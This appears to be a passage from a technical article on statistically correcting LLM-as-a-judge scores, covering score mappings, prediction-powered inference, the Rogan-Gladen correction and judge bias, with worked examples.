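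A straight line can also repair the slope. The compressing grader in the earlier example gave scores of 3.5 + 0.5 × quality, so the correction is:

quality = 2 × score − 7

The correction turns a 4 into a 1 and an 8 into a 9, which are the correct scores for the worst and best items, but it also doubles the grader's random errors. If the grader gives 6.5 where it should have given 6, the corrected score is a full point too high.

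If the relationship between the grader's scores and the human labels isn't linear, a more flexible monotone mapping can fit it. This mapping replaces each score with the average human label for items that received it, and merges neighbouring scores whose averages are in the wrong order. Suppose a grader's 6s average 3.0 on the human scale, its 7s average 5.0, its 8s average 4.6 and its 9s average 7.0. With equal numbers of 7s and 8s, both become 4.8. The mapping can correct scores that are too high or too low overall, or unevenly spaced, but it can't break ties or reorder items that the grader ranked wrongly. In this example it also creates ties, because the labels provide no evidence that an 8 from this grader is better than a 7.

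Errors in human labels can make a mapping less accurate. Licht and colleagues selected pairs of immigration answers that the models and the original human comparisons had ranked in opposite orders. Four new annotators, including two of the study's authors, agreed with the models on the vast majority of these pairs.

### Estimating an average from a few labels

Often nobody needs a correct score for each item. A team may only want to know a chatbot's average score or the share of its answers that are right. It can then combine a few human labels with a large number of model scores, using a method called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the general form as:

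estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average on labelled items)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. With λ = 1, it is the judge's average on the unlabelled items minus its bias measured on the labelled ones. A tuned version, PPI++, sets λ to minimize uncertainty.

Another approach, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from medical testing and applies to right-or-wrong verdicts. If q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then:

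estimate = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,200 answers and people check a random 200. They find 120 right and 80 wrong. The judge accepts 108 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, so q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. It also accepts 66% of the 1,000 unchecked answers. The formulas that Chen and colleagues set out give these results:

| Method | Estimated share of right answers | 95% confidence interval |
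|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 66% | 63.1% to 68.9% |
| Human labels alone | 60% | 53.2% to 66.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60% | 50.1% to 69.9% |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 60% | 53.5% to 66.5% |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.53) | 60% | 54.4% to 65.6% |

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes 60%, the best estimate. Subtracting six points would improve the estimate, but the interval would still be too narrow because the six-point correction is itself estimated from only 200 labels. PPI includes that uncertainty.

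The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from human labels alone, even though it uses a thousand more verdicts. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested seven judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, PPI gives a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when the labelled items are a random sample.

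Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen when the labelled items are not typical. Suppose people had instead checked 100 right and 100 wrong answers from an older dataset. The judge would have accepted 60% of them, ten points too many. PPI with λ = 1 would subtract those ten points from 66% and give 56%, which is too low. Rogan–Gladen would still give the correct 60% if the judge's two error rates were the same in both sets.

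That condition can fail when a team compares several models. A judge might accept wrong answers more often from a model with a confident style, and a single set of error rates would then favour that model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends checking the judge's accuracy separately for each model and warns against sharing one set of labels between models by default.

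### Finding a real difference and avoiding a false one

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses synthetic data to illustrate a judge whose bias differs between the things being compared. In the example, a student tests whether new instructions improve an AI tool's written feedback on 60 practice interviews. A judge scores the feedback for each interview out of 25, before and after the change. The new feedback is truly 1.5 points better, but it is also shorter, and the judge gives higher scores to longer feedback.

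The judge's scores show a change of −0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the new instructions appear to make no difference. After the student labels 15 random interviews in both versions, PPI estimates a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The student doesn't need to know that length caused the error. Adding a single offset to the judge's scores would not have helped, because it would have shifted both versions equally.

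The opposite mistake occurred with real essays by students learning English. Arawjo averaged six judges' scores on 860 essays about four topics. The judges agreed fairly well with human raters (weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect). But their scores differed between topics far more than chance would explain (p = 0.0002), while the trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had scored one topic about 0.15 points too high and another slightly too low. With 30 human-labelled essays for each topic, the corrected test found no significant difference either (p = 0.31).

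This kind of error can occur even when a judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge has little random error to hide a small bias, so the bias looks like a real effect.

The benefit of adding a judge depends on how closely its scores follow the human ones. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative on their own:

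effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all items))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. In the chatbot example, ρ² is about 0.39, so 200 labels and 1,000 further verdicts are equivalent to about 294 labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The labelled items must be a random sample, and nobody should have used them to improve the judge's prompt. He advises at least 30 labelled items for each condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum.

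Researchers can also correct quantities other than averages in this way. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search engines, where people label single documents but researchers want to measure the share of relevant documents among the top results for each query.

None of these estimates corrects the score of an individual item. Knowing the true class average doesn't help a teacher decide whether one essay passes; that would take a mapping or a better grader. The estimates may also reduce the labeling needed only slightly. With 30 labels, 300 items and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 labels, so it may be simpler to leave the judge out and have people score a few more items.
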